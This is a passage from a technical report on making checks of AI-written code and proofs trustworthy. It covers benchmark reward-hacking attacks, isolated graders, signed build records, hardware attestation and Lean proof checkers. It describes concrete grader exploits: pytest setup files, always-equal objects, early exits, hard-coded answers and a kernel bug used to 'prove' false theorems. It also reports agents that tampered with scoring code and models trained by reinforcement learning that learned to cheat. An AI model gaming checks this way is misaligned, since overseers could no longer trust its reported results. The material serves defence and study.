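BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks and produced a working attack on each benchmark. On nine of them, the attacks achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the varied tasks kept the share of successful attacks below 90%. The most common causes of the successful attacks were isolation failures and trust in untrusted output. Each such flaw tends to affect every task in a benchmark, whereas a weak test often affects only one.

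The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack usually found new ones, and only four repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. They write that "a code-only patch cannot move the trust boundary back into place" when the agent and the grader share an environment.

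Work continued on the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, under 10% of tasks were hackable in each, and BenchJack found no attack on WebArena or OSWorld. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a different attacker might still succeed where BenchJack failed.

A second result suggests that isolation makes repairs more effective. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a project that ran a similar loop of attacks and repairs with the grader in an isolated sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, where BenchJack's repairs had failed, the loop lowered Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%. The two projects differed in other ways, so isolation may not explain the whole improvement.

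### Separating the grader from the submission

SWE-bench is flawed because its grader accepts test results that a submission can control. Before grading, the benchmark restores the test files on its list, but a submission can still add a pytest setup file of the kind described earlier. That file runs in the same Python process that runs the tests and reports their results, so it can change those results before the grader reads them. BenchJack's attack needed only a nine-line file.

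A pipeline is safer if it starts with a trusted copy of the whole project, including its tests, build scripts and list of dependencies, and copies in only the source files that the task allows the agent to change. This leaves out any unexpected configuration file the agent added. Restoring a list of files to their trusted versions can miss such a file, because nobody can list every file an agent might add.

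The pipeline also needs a fresh environment. In FrontierSWE, the agent and the grader use the same sandbox one after the other. An agent can leave a result file where the grader would write its own, and if the grading script stops early, the benchmark reads the agent's file. An altered program on the machine can also produce a false result, as with the replaced download utility in Terminal-Bench. To prevent both, the pipeline can copy out the permitted source files, discard the agent's machine and start another from an image the agent has never touched. Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary environment that GitHub destroys after each session, according to GitHub's *Application card*. Teams that run CI on their own machines have to arrange this themselves.

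A new machine can still receive old files through a cache, where CI jobs store downloaded packages and build results to save time. If an agent's job can write to the cache, it can leave an altered package for a later, trusted job to load. GitHub therefore gives `pull_request_target` workflows read-only access to the default branch's cache unless a maintainer overrides this.

Finally, the account that runs the submission should have no power over the grader. The AgentBench container in the table ran with full administrator rights and could start and control other containers on the same machine. It needed neither, because its job was to compare answers from a database. Such permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they can turn a small flaw into control of the whole machine.

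Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 30 questions. It recommends running the grader outside the agent's container, or at least separating the two with the operating system's file permissions. It also includes a test that any team can easily run, in which a "null agent" submits an empty response to every task. Any task on which this agent scores above zero has a flaw in its evaluation logic.

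Besides running their scripted attacks, Atinafu and Cohen measured how much a protected grader helps when nobody tells the agent to cheat. They asked agents based on the same two language models only to improve their scores. When the agents could edit the scoring code, they changed how the score was calculated or reported in about half the runs. When the score came from a clean copy outside the workspace, no tampering succeeded.

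The 50% figure is much higher than the tampering rates in most other studies, and it may reflect the set-up more than how agents behave in general. Two agent designs each supplied half the runs, and the rate was 50% with both language models, so one design could account for all the tampering. The drop to zero is more informative, because edits to the agent's copy of the scoring code could no longer affect the score.

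### Comparing returned values as plain data

Even on a fresh machine with trusted tests, the grader has to run the agent's code to find out whether it works. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compares two ways of running it.

Its leaky evaluator runs the submission under pytest, so the tests and the agent's code share a process. The researchers studied three ways a submission can exploit this. It can end the process with a success code before any test records a failure. It can return an object that compares as equal to anything the test checks it against. It can also add a configuration file that changes the reported results, as in SWE-bench.

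The object works because of how Python compares values. Suppose a function should return 5 and the test checks `result == 5`. If `result` is an ordinary number, Python does the comparison itself. If `result` is an object defined by the submission, Python runs the submission's own code to compare them, so the agent's code determines whether the check passes.

The strict evaluator does not use pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function on each test input, converts the returned value to text and compares the text with the expected answer. This defeats each of the three methods for a different reason:

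- If the process ends early, there is no returned value, which counts as a failure.
- Text has no code attached, so an object cannot influence the comparison.
- Nothing loads the pytest configuration file.

The researchers trained four open models by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, using the leaky evaluator to decide the reward. In one set of experiments, the prompt described the three exploits. The pass rate under the leaky evaluator rose during training, while the pass rate under the strict one stayed near zero. Someone who saw only the leaky evaluator's results would have concluded that the models were learning to program. Telling the models not to use the exploits delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

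The strict evaluator only audited the results and never supplied the reward, so the models had no incentive to get around it. The experiment therefore does not show how well it would resist a model trained to beat it. In other experiments, where models had learned about the exploits from training documents, some submissions did pass the strict evaluator. Most of those from the Qwen models had hard-coded the test answers. Running the evaluator in a separate process does not prevent hard-coding, and held-out tests are a better defence against it.

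A team can build a stricter version of the same design:

1. The grader keeps the expected answers and runs under a different account, preferably on a different machine.
2. It starts a worker that contains the submission and one test input, with no expected answers, no secrets and no network access.
3. The worker calls the function and sends back the result in a simple data format such as JSON.
4. The grader reads the reply with a parser that only recognises data. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a failure.
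5. The grader compares the value with the expected answer and records the verdict.

The separate account matters because two processes under the same account can usually change each other's files. A grader can still undo this separation by executing what it receives, which is why the parser matters. AgentBench's grader ran certain answers as Python code, so a submission could replace the comparison routine and make every later answer pass.

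The submission still controls everything the worker sends back. That is acceptable when the test checks the returned value itself. If a sorting function returns correctly sorted lists for unseen inputs, what else happened inside the worker matters little. But if the worker returns "all 12 tests passed", the grader is again trusting a result that the submission could have faked. The same applies to a running time measured inside the worker, so the grader should do the timing.

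Some tests, including many unit tests, are hard to convert to this form because they examine objects inside the program, replace parts of it with stand-ins or check which error it raises. Teams can sometimes test the same behaviour through the program's command line or network interface, but they have to rewrite the tests. Text comparison can also reject correct work, for example when two programs return the same set of items but print them in a different order. The researchers knew that their strict evaluator could fail submissions for reasons unrelated to hacking, so they confirmed a hack only when a submission contained a known exploit, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

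Better isolation does not make the tests more thorough. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing benchmark attempts violated a requirement of the task.

### Returning the result

An agent may not need to run any tests if it can mark a check as passed itself. On GitHub, any person or program with write access to a repository can set the state of any status check, including a required one. Naming a particular GitHub App as the expected source of the result prevents this, because GitHub then blocks the merge if the status comes from anyone else.

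This protection depends on keeping the app separate from the agent. Ordinary GitHub workflows all report through the same GitHub Actions app, so if that app is the expected source, a workflow that the agent has edited may be able to report under the right name. Using a separate app whose key only the grader holds avoids this. When a result passes through several systems, the grader can also sign it.

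The channel should treat a missing result as a failure. GitHub's merge queue does this when a check does not report within the time limit. MLE-bench, by contrast, does not count a crashed grader against the submission.

The checks also have to pass on the version that will be merged. When checks are required, GitHub by default requires a branch to be up to date with its target before merging, so a pass from before other people's changes to the target is not enough.

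Put together, these measures give a route like the following for one bug fix:

1. The agent pushes its fix to a branch, using a token that cannot edit workflows or set status checks.
2. A required workflow starts from a repository that the agent cannot write to.
3. The workflow takes the tests, Makefile and dependency list from the protected branch and copies in only the agent's changes to the `src` folder.
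4. A temporary worker runs the code on each test input and returns the values as text.
5. The grader, on another machine, compares the values and reports through its own app.

Under the earlier definition of reach, the agent can reach everything the worker can write, including its temporary disk and its replies, because the agent can write the files in `src` and the worker executes them. The agent's reach does not extend to the grader, because the grader reads the replies but takes no instructions or settings from them. The tests, the expected answers and the verdict therefore stay out of reach as long as the worker's isolation holds and the grader has no flaw in how it reads text.

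### Costs and remaining weaknesses

In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, the median run took about 25% to 31% longer when protected code calculated the score. With a dummy agent that made no edits, protected scoring and a block on test data together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the gap to active agents triggering more evaluations, each with its own trusted calculation. Starting a new machine for every submission would add further delay, which the experiments did not measure.

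Reworking tests also takes people's time. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task.

The rules also block legitimate work. A bug fix may need a new dependency, a corrected test or a change to the Makefile, and a path rule cannot distinguish these from tampering. If the pipeline copies in only the `src` folder, it may fail a good fix because it leaves out a file the fix needs. Someone then has to approve the wider change, and frequent requests can tempt a team to loosen the rules. GitHub lets projects turn off its new checkout protection because some need to run proposed code with access to a private package registry. It named the setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that reviewers would notice it.

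Finally, the sandbox itself may have flaws. Atinafu and Cohen did not study attacks on the operating system, so their zero rate applies only to agents that stay inside the workspace. The agents that escaped a container at OpenAI in July 2026 used a flaw in the Linux kernel, which all containers on a machine share. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would also have to break through the software that separates it from the host. If the grader and its expected answers are on a different computer, taking over the worker's machine does not by itself give the agent access to them.

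## Signed build records and hardware attestation

Separating the grader from the agent protects a check's result while the pipeline produces it. A customer or another team that later receives the program sees only a file and perhaps a passing mark, and has to trust the project's account of how the check ran. Provenance is a signed record of which source, instructions and machine produced a file, and it lets outsiders verify part of that account themselves.

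### What a provenance record contains

A common format for build records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between source and user. The table breaks down a shortened example for a Rust program, taken from *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a paper on builds inside protected hardware.

| Part of the record | Example | What it tells the consumer |
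|---|---|---|
| Output | `my-app`, with its SHA-256 hash | Which exact file the record describes |
| Request | The `main` branch of the project's repository | What someone asked the service to build |
| Source and packages | Commit `a1b2c3d4`; `serde` 1.0.228 with its hash | What the service actually fetched |
| Build type | Cargo, Rust's build tool | How to interpret the other settings |
| Builder | The name of the build service | Who vouches for the record |

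The request and the fetched source are separate entries because a branch changes with every merge, while a commit hash identifies one fixed version of every file. The commit also covers the build definition (the Makefile and any other scripts and settings in the repository), so a consumer with access to the repository can look up the instructions the build followed.

The signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can calculate for a given record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A consumer's software then does three things:

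1. It checks the signature against the key of a build service that the consumer trusts.
2. It hashes the file and compares the result with the hash in the record.
3. It compares the builder, repository, branch and settings with the values the consumer expects.

The third step is easy to leave out because someone has to write down the expected values. On 1 June 2026, attackers published versions of more than 30 Red Hat npm packages containing a worm that steals passwords and keys. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a maintainer's account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches. The packages had valid provenance because the build service had run that workflow. Provenance records normally name the branch, so a consumer who accepted only releases from `main` would probably have rejected the packages.

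### The SLSA build levels

Version 1.2 of the specification grades build services by how hard it is to forge their records, as SLSA's *Build* sets out.

| Level | Requirement | What forging a record takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no record |
| 1 | A record exists, possibly unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
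| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets from the project's own build steps | Exploiting a flaw that most attackers could not |

Level 2 protects against changes after the build, such as someone replacing the file on a download server. Level 3 adds protection during the build. Each level applies to a single build, so a Level 3 program can contain packages with no build record.

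The specification gives unit tests as an example of work that needs only Level 0. A project can therefore reach Level 3 without any record that its tests ran. For consumers to rely on the test verdict, the project also has to produce a signed record of it.

### Keeping the signing key away from build steps

The specification divides a build service into a build environment, which runs whatever commands the project supplies, and a control plane, which starts that environment and writes the record. At Level 3, the project's commands must have no access to the secrets used to sign the record.

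A coding agent's pipeline needs the same separation. The agent may be able to edit the Makefile, the tests and the program, all of which run in the build environment. If the signing key is also in that environment, the agent's code can use it to sign a record of a test run that never happened. The record is then within the agent's reach, as defined earlier, and a valid signature doesn't make it more credible.

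On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) traces the attack to three weaknesses. A workflow with too many permissions ran code from a stranger's pull request. That code left altered files in a cache, and the project's release workflow later loaded them. Code in those files then read a temporary credential from the release job's memory and used it to publish the packages.

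The records on these packages were genuine and named the right repository, workflow and branch, so comparing them with expected values would not have helped. Both release runs failed because the workflow's test step caught a problem, but the packages had already been published with the stolen credential.

According to SLSA's analysis, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require isolation, though some reports described the records as Level 3. A Level 3 service would have blocked both the shared cache and access to the credential. On GitHub, projects can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. They then depend on whoever controls that workflow, and the separation is lost if an agent can edit it.

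### Signing the required steps in advance

A build record does not show which other steps the project required. In in-toto, a framework for checking a whole sequence of steps, the project owner specifies these beforehand in a signed layout, a file that lists the steps and the public keys of the people or programs allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a link file, which records the command and the hashes of the input and output files. The layout can also define inspections, further checks that run when a consumer verifies the product.

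in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* has a project owner, Alice, who authorises Bob and Carl to perform different steps. Suppose a coding agent takes Bob's place, a test service takes Carl's, and a build service packages the result. Alice signs a layout with three steps:

1. `edit`, which the agent signs.
2. `test`, which the test service signs, using exactly the files that came out of `edit`.
3. `package`, which the build service signs, using the same files.

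She adds an inspection that reads the test report and accepts only a pass.

The agent writes a fix that fails a test. Because the agent can start the packaging job itself, it skips `test`, and the build service packages the code and signs an accurate link file. The consumer's software verifies Alice's signature and finds valid link files for `edit` and `package` but none for `test`, so it rejects the package.

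The agent could try to fill the gap in several ways:

| What the agent supplies for `test` | What the consumer's software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A link file signed with the agent's own key | The layout does not allow that key for `test` | Rejected |
| The test service's link file for an earlier version | Its file hashes differ from those in the `edit` link file | Rejected |
| A genuine link file for the failing run | The inspection finds a failed test | Rejected |
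| A genuine link file for a run with an altered Makefile | Everything is in order, unless the layout fixes the Makefile's hash | Accepted |

These rejections depend on the consumer getting Alice's public key from a source the agent cannot alter, and on the agent having no access to the test service's key. The in-toto specification also assumes that no two developers jointly introduce a vulnerability, whether they collude or someone deceives them. The comparable danger here is that the test service signs whatever the agent's code reports instead of comparing the returned values itself.

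### Public logs

Someone who steals a signing key can make a false record and show it to one victim while everyone else sees the real one. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. Its operator can add records to this public list, but nobody can change or delete an old one unnoticed.

The log combines the hashes of its records in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With four records whose hashes are a, b, c and d:

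root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b). Anyone who has c can then recompute the root. The proof grows slowly with the log, needing only about 20 hashes for a million records. A similar short proof shows that a newer root still includes every older record in the same order.

The consumer's software rejects any record that lacks such a proof. To fool even one victim, an attacker must therefore put the false record in the log, where the project's owner can find it. The log's operator could keep two versions and show one to the victim and the other to the owner, but the versions would have different roots, so users can detect this by comparing roots. They can also require a root signed by several independent witnesses.

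A public log exposes a false build record only if someone checks it. Sigstore, the signing service behind npm's provenance, keeps such a log, but the records for the malicious TanStack packages looked ordinary, so someone had to notice that the project had not intended those releases. SLSA's analysis suggests an automatic alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, which would have caught this attack within minutes.

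### Builds in protected hardware

Even with Level 3 records and a public log, consumers have to trust the company that runs the build service, because its administrators could alter the build machine. An attested build shifts much of this trust to the company that made the processor.

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a program's memory and prevents other software from reading or changing it. Current server processors from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine this way, even from the administrators of the computer it runs on. The processor also holds a key that software cannot normally read, and uses it to sign reports about what the virtual machine loaded.

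Kettle, an open-source system from the company Confidential.ai, works as follows:

1. The requester sends a commit identifier and a nonce, a random number used once.
2. The host starts a new protected virtual machine. As each component loads, the processor adds its hash to a running measurement: new = H(old, hash of the component). This covers the firmware, the operating system kernel and its start-up settings, the system image and Kettle itself.
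3. Kettle fetches the source and packages and stops if any hash differs from the project's list.
4. It runs the build, hashes the output and writes a provenance record in the SLSA format.
5. It hands the processor the record's hash and the nonce. The processor signs a report that contains both, together with the measurement.

A consumer checks that the signature traces back to AMD or Intel and that the measurement matches a known release of Kettle. If the host had loaded an altered copy of Kettle, the measurement would differ. The consumer then checks that the nonce is correct, that the record matches the hash in the report, and that the program matches the hash in the record.

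Unlike independent rebuilding, Kettle does not require the build to give identical results each time. Nobody has to repeat the build, so a consumer needs neither the toolchain nor comparable computing power. Kettle also suits private code, because it can prove what it is before the requester sends any source, then receive the source over an encrypted connection that the host cannot read.

Signatures can make a build harder to reproduce. The Reproducible Builds report for March 2026 describes this problem for Linux kernel modules, whose integrity checks rely on signatures. If each build generates a new key, the results differ, while a fixed key stops outsiders from repeating the build. Thomas Weißschuh has proposed checking modules by their hashes instead. Kettle avoids the problem by keeping its signature in a separate report.

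Attested builds still depend partly on rebuilding, because a measurement is useful only if the consumer knows what it should be. Confidential.ai therefore makes Kettle and its system image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them from source and calculate the expected value.

Kettle writes its record inside the same virtual machine that runs the project's build scripts, and a sandbox between them is still only planned. Arko and Asad argue that Kettle meets Level 3, partly because no software in the virtual machine can reach the processor's key. But a hostile script that took control of the machine could, without needing the key, change the record before Kettle submitted it, and the processor would sign the false version. The measurement would still look normal because it covers only what loaded at the start. Hugenroth and colleagues had already included such a sandbox in a 2025 design, and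 a team that builds agent-written code should insist on one.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several cheap attacks on these processors. Each requires someone to attach a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device for one attack, Battering RAM, costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that hobbyists could carry out for under $1,000. The attack extracted signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key could produce a valid report for a protected build that never took place.

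The weakness comes from how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that the technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view, but it still provided updates for another physical attack, which its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed in August 2026. That attack could let an attacker run code on the security processor that signs the reports.

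An agent confined to a CI job cannot attach a device to a server, so these attacks matter mainly when the consumer distrusts whoever has physical control of the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that organisations sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor they manage. A consumer can then reject reports from machines outside, for example, a particular cloud provider's data centres. The extra check took about five milliseconds, but the scheme again requires some of the trust in operators that attested builds were meant to remove.

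Software attacks are a more direct concern. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan server processors without any special device. An attacker needs full control of the host, which an agent could gain by escaping from a badly isolated job. The attacker can then forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest firmware does not help. Milan was the first generation with this kind of protection, and anyone relying on these reports can refuse those from Milan processors.

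### When the approved instructions are weak

None of these methods solves the Makefile example from the start of this report. If the agent has permission to replace the test commands with `true`, the test service records a pass and signs it, even though no tests ran. The record is accurate, the log contains it, and protected hardware would confirm every detail. A valid signature proves which instructions ran, but not that they tested anything.

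A consumer can narrow this gap by specifying the hashes of the approved Makefile and test files in the layout, so that any edit causes a rejection until the owner signs a new layout. Along with the build record, a consumer can require a record of how a change entered the repository, including whether it met the project's review requirements. SLSA version 1.2 grades such records in its Source Track. Neither measure helps if the owner or reviewer approves the weakened Makefile, and in-toto explicitly assumes that the owner's layout provides meaningful testing and review.

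When code is private, the consumer may be unable to examine the build instructions. *Attestable Audit* (2026) uses attested builds to certify software without revealing its source. The certificate identifies the source and the build configuration by their hashes and records that they produced a particular program. A consumer can compare the certificates of two releases to see whether the configuration changed, but not whether the change removed a test.

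## Proof checkers as judges of AI-written proofs

A signed build record can show that the approved tests ran, but tests cover only the inputs someone chose. Proof assistants such as Lean allow a much stricter check. People or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is correct, any theorem it accepts holds in every case. A pipeline can also keep this check further from an agent's reach than most others, because the kernel reads the proof as data and doesn't need to run the agent's code. In November 2026, mathematicians relied on such checks to accept an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But earlier that year, people using AI had found ways to make kernels accept false theorems.

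### Why a small program can judge a powerful one

Finding a proof can take years, but checking a finished one only requires applying fixed rules. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a value of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by working out the value's type and comparing it with the statement.

For example, this theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

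```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, and `h` is a given proof of "P and Q". The second half of `h` proves Q and the first half proves P, so the pair on the right proves "Q and P", as required. If an agent writes `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the pair proves "P and Q", which is a different type, so the proof fails. The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

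Few people write long proofs in this basic form. Most use tactics, small programs that search for the missing steps, and Lean's elaborator assembles the full proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the elaborator is untrusted by design (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A faulty tactic or a hostile agent can send the kernel nonsense, and the kernel has to reject it on its own.

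Checking a proof can be far quicker than finding one. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann Hypothesis in 1859, and the proof came 167 years later. One checker then checked all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

### Where a Lean project can still mislead

Lean tactics are programs, so building a project runs code that the agent wrote. That code can do anything its user account allows, including changing files that a later check depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks.

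| Check | What it catches | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, honest bugs in tactics | A gap in an earlier theorem that the proof uses |
| Listing the axioms | Gaps anywhere in the proof, extra assumptions | Code that records a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
| Rechecking the compiled files | Theorems recorded that way | Specially crafted files, or a change to what the statement means |
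| Comparator | Both of those | Faults in the kernel, the sandbox or the trusted statement |

An axiom is something a proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms. It also allows the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, and `sorry` appears as an extra axiom in the list of axioms the proof uses.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. While using GPT-5.6, the company found a flaw in how Lean extracts a piece of text. For a piece at an enormously high position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole original. A short script used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and blue check marks appeared beside it. The kernel was not at fault, because the script used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the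 answer as an axiom, and that axiom appeared in the list.

Lean's guidance classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious", whatever the AI's intentions, and recommends always checking them with Comparator. An earlier version of the Lean Language Reference recommended Comparator only for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes.

### Comparator step by step

The nonprofit Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in a mathematics competition. Whoever wants the proof writes a file called `Challenge.lean`, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. The agent supplies `Solution.lean`, with the same theorem and a real proof. A settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms the proof may use. Lean's *Comparator* then describes these steps:

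1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system, but it can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files.
2. A program called lean4export, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled challenge to plain data.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way. The agent's code runs only during this build.
4. Comparator checks that the theorem, and every definition its statement uses, are the same in both exports.
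5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It feeds the solution's export to the kernel, which checks everything again from the beginning.

The fourth step prevents an agent from changing the meaning of a word in the theorem. Suppose the theorem is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An agent could define "prime" in its own file so that every number is prime, which would make the theorem trivial. The theorem's statement would look the same in both files, but Comparator would reject the solution because the definitions differ.

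Comparator uses exported data because Lean normally loads its compiled files straight into memory and follows the memory addresses inside them, so a crafted file could corrupt the checker. The strict graders described earlier parse an agent's output as plain data for a similar reason. Those graders still can't rely on a submission's own report that it passed, but a proof can be checked even if the agent controls every byte of the export, because the proof contains its own evidence and the kernel recomputes each step.

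Comparator's guarantee depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The agent controls neither the challenge's imports nor the project settings | The agent changes what the theorem means |
| Nobody has already compiled the agent's files on this machine | The agent's code may have altered the challenge |
| The sandbox and export programs are genuine | An altered program exports false data |
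| The sandbox works, and Comparator does not run with administrator rights | The agent's code escapes and alters the checker |
| At least one of the kernels in use is correct | A false proof passes |

If the first assumption fails, the result is much like the Makefile example. Suppose the challenge imports a file, `Defs.lean`, that defines "prime", and the agent can edit it. The agent changes the definition to include every number. The challenge and the solution both import the altered file, so their definitions match. The proof is now easy and the kernel correctly accepts it, but it no longer proves what the challenge's author intended. The agent must therefore be unable to edit any file the challenge imports, directly or through other files.

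### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

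They used four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post published nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's version says:

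if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Mathlib already contained this statement more than a year before the proof, when Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, and Alpöge and Claude did not need to write their own. Community members copied the statement into a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and the whole check depended on that file. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies, which ruled out a hidden change to a definition.

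Dozens of people then compiled the library and obtained the same export. Sutherland published the file (about 62 GB unpacked) and its hash. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reported a separate build from Alpöge's archive and a scan of the source for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

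Two tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that the library's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several kernels then checked the export. The independent kernel nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Another kernel, lean4lean, checked the compiled files instead and at first accepted all but five. Those five hit its step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

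The copies of con-leche and its sister checker con-ron that came with the latest version of Lean declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland recorded this as neither a pass nor a rejection, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. Apart from lean4lean, these kernels worked on an inert export, so any malicious code in the library could not run alongside them.

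Most of these steps have a counterpart in ordinary software building:

| Step in the Riemann check | Counterpart | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is in a file that imports only Mathlib | Tests come from a protected branch | The agent changes the question |
| Dozens of people produce the same export | Independent rebuilders | One machine alters the output |
| Mathlib files match the official copies | A release matches its repository | Someone alters a dependency |
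| Several kernels check the proof | A second compiler | One tool has a fault or a hidden change |
| Most of the kernels read an inert export | The grader parses returned values as data | The agent's code interferes with the grader |

The comparison with second compilers is loose. Double-compiling produces two files that must match bit for bit, but each kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so two kernels can both accept it for unrelated wrong reasons.

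Rebuilding also matters less for a proof than for a program. A program built on a compromised machine may contain a back door even if it passes its tests, but the validity of an exported proof doesn't depend on where it came from. Anyone with about 100 GB of memory can download Sutherland's files and check the theorem without building the library. The matching exports show only that the published source produces this proof.

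On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein checked it using Comparator with six kernels, and all six accepted it in a five-hour run. Waterloo's computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, so he ran the check without it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks on the original proof, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to find. The published files and hashes let other people repeat the checks without Claude.

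### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no `sorry` in it. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any statement. Gopinathan reported the problem as issue #14576, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) is dated the same day.

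The fault was in how the kernel handled nested data types. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its values, and the definition is nested if it puts the new type inside another type. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, which puts the tree type inside the list type. The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the translation dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof had a malformed expression as that parameter.

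nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated fault. When a proof took one component out of a larger value, nanoda did not verify the name of the value's type. Its developers had fixed this a week before Gopinathan's report. The malformed expression in Kumar's proof was one that the older nanoda accepted, so each checker missed the error for its own reason. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

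Comparator did not prevent any of this, because the faulty definition survived the export and Comparator's last step used the same kernel. It would have prevented the exploitation of a different bug, which Lean's developers had fixed on 22 July. Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Comparator keeps an agent's code separate from the kernel, which protects the kernel from that code but cannot correct a mistake in the kernel's rules.

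Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the Collatz bug either, since the elaborator would have caught the malformed expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel, so some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write the compiled files by hand. A judge must remain sound even when an untrusted component gives it bad input.

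Kumar's disproof is good evidence that AI can help someone get a false theorem past two checkers, but not that agents do so by themselves. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to.

### More kernel bugs and a dispute over their cause

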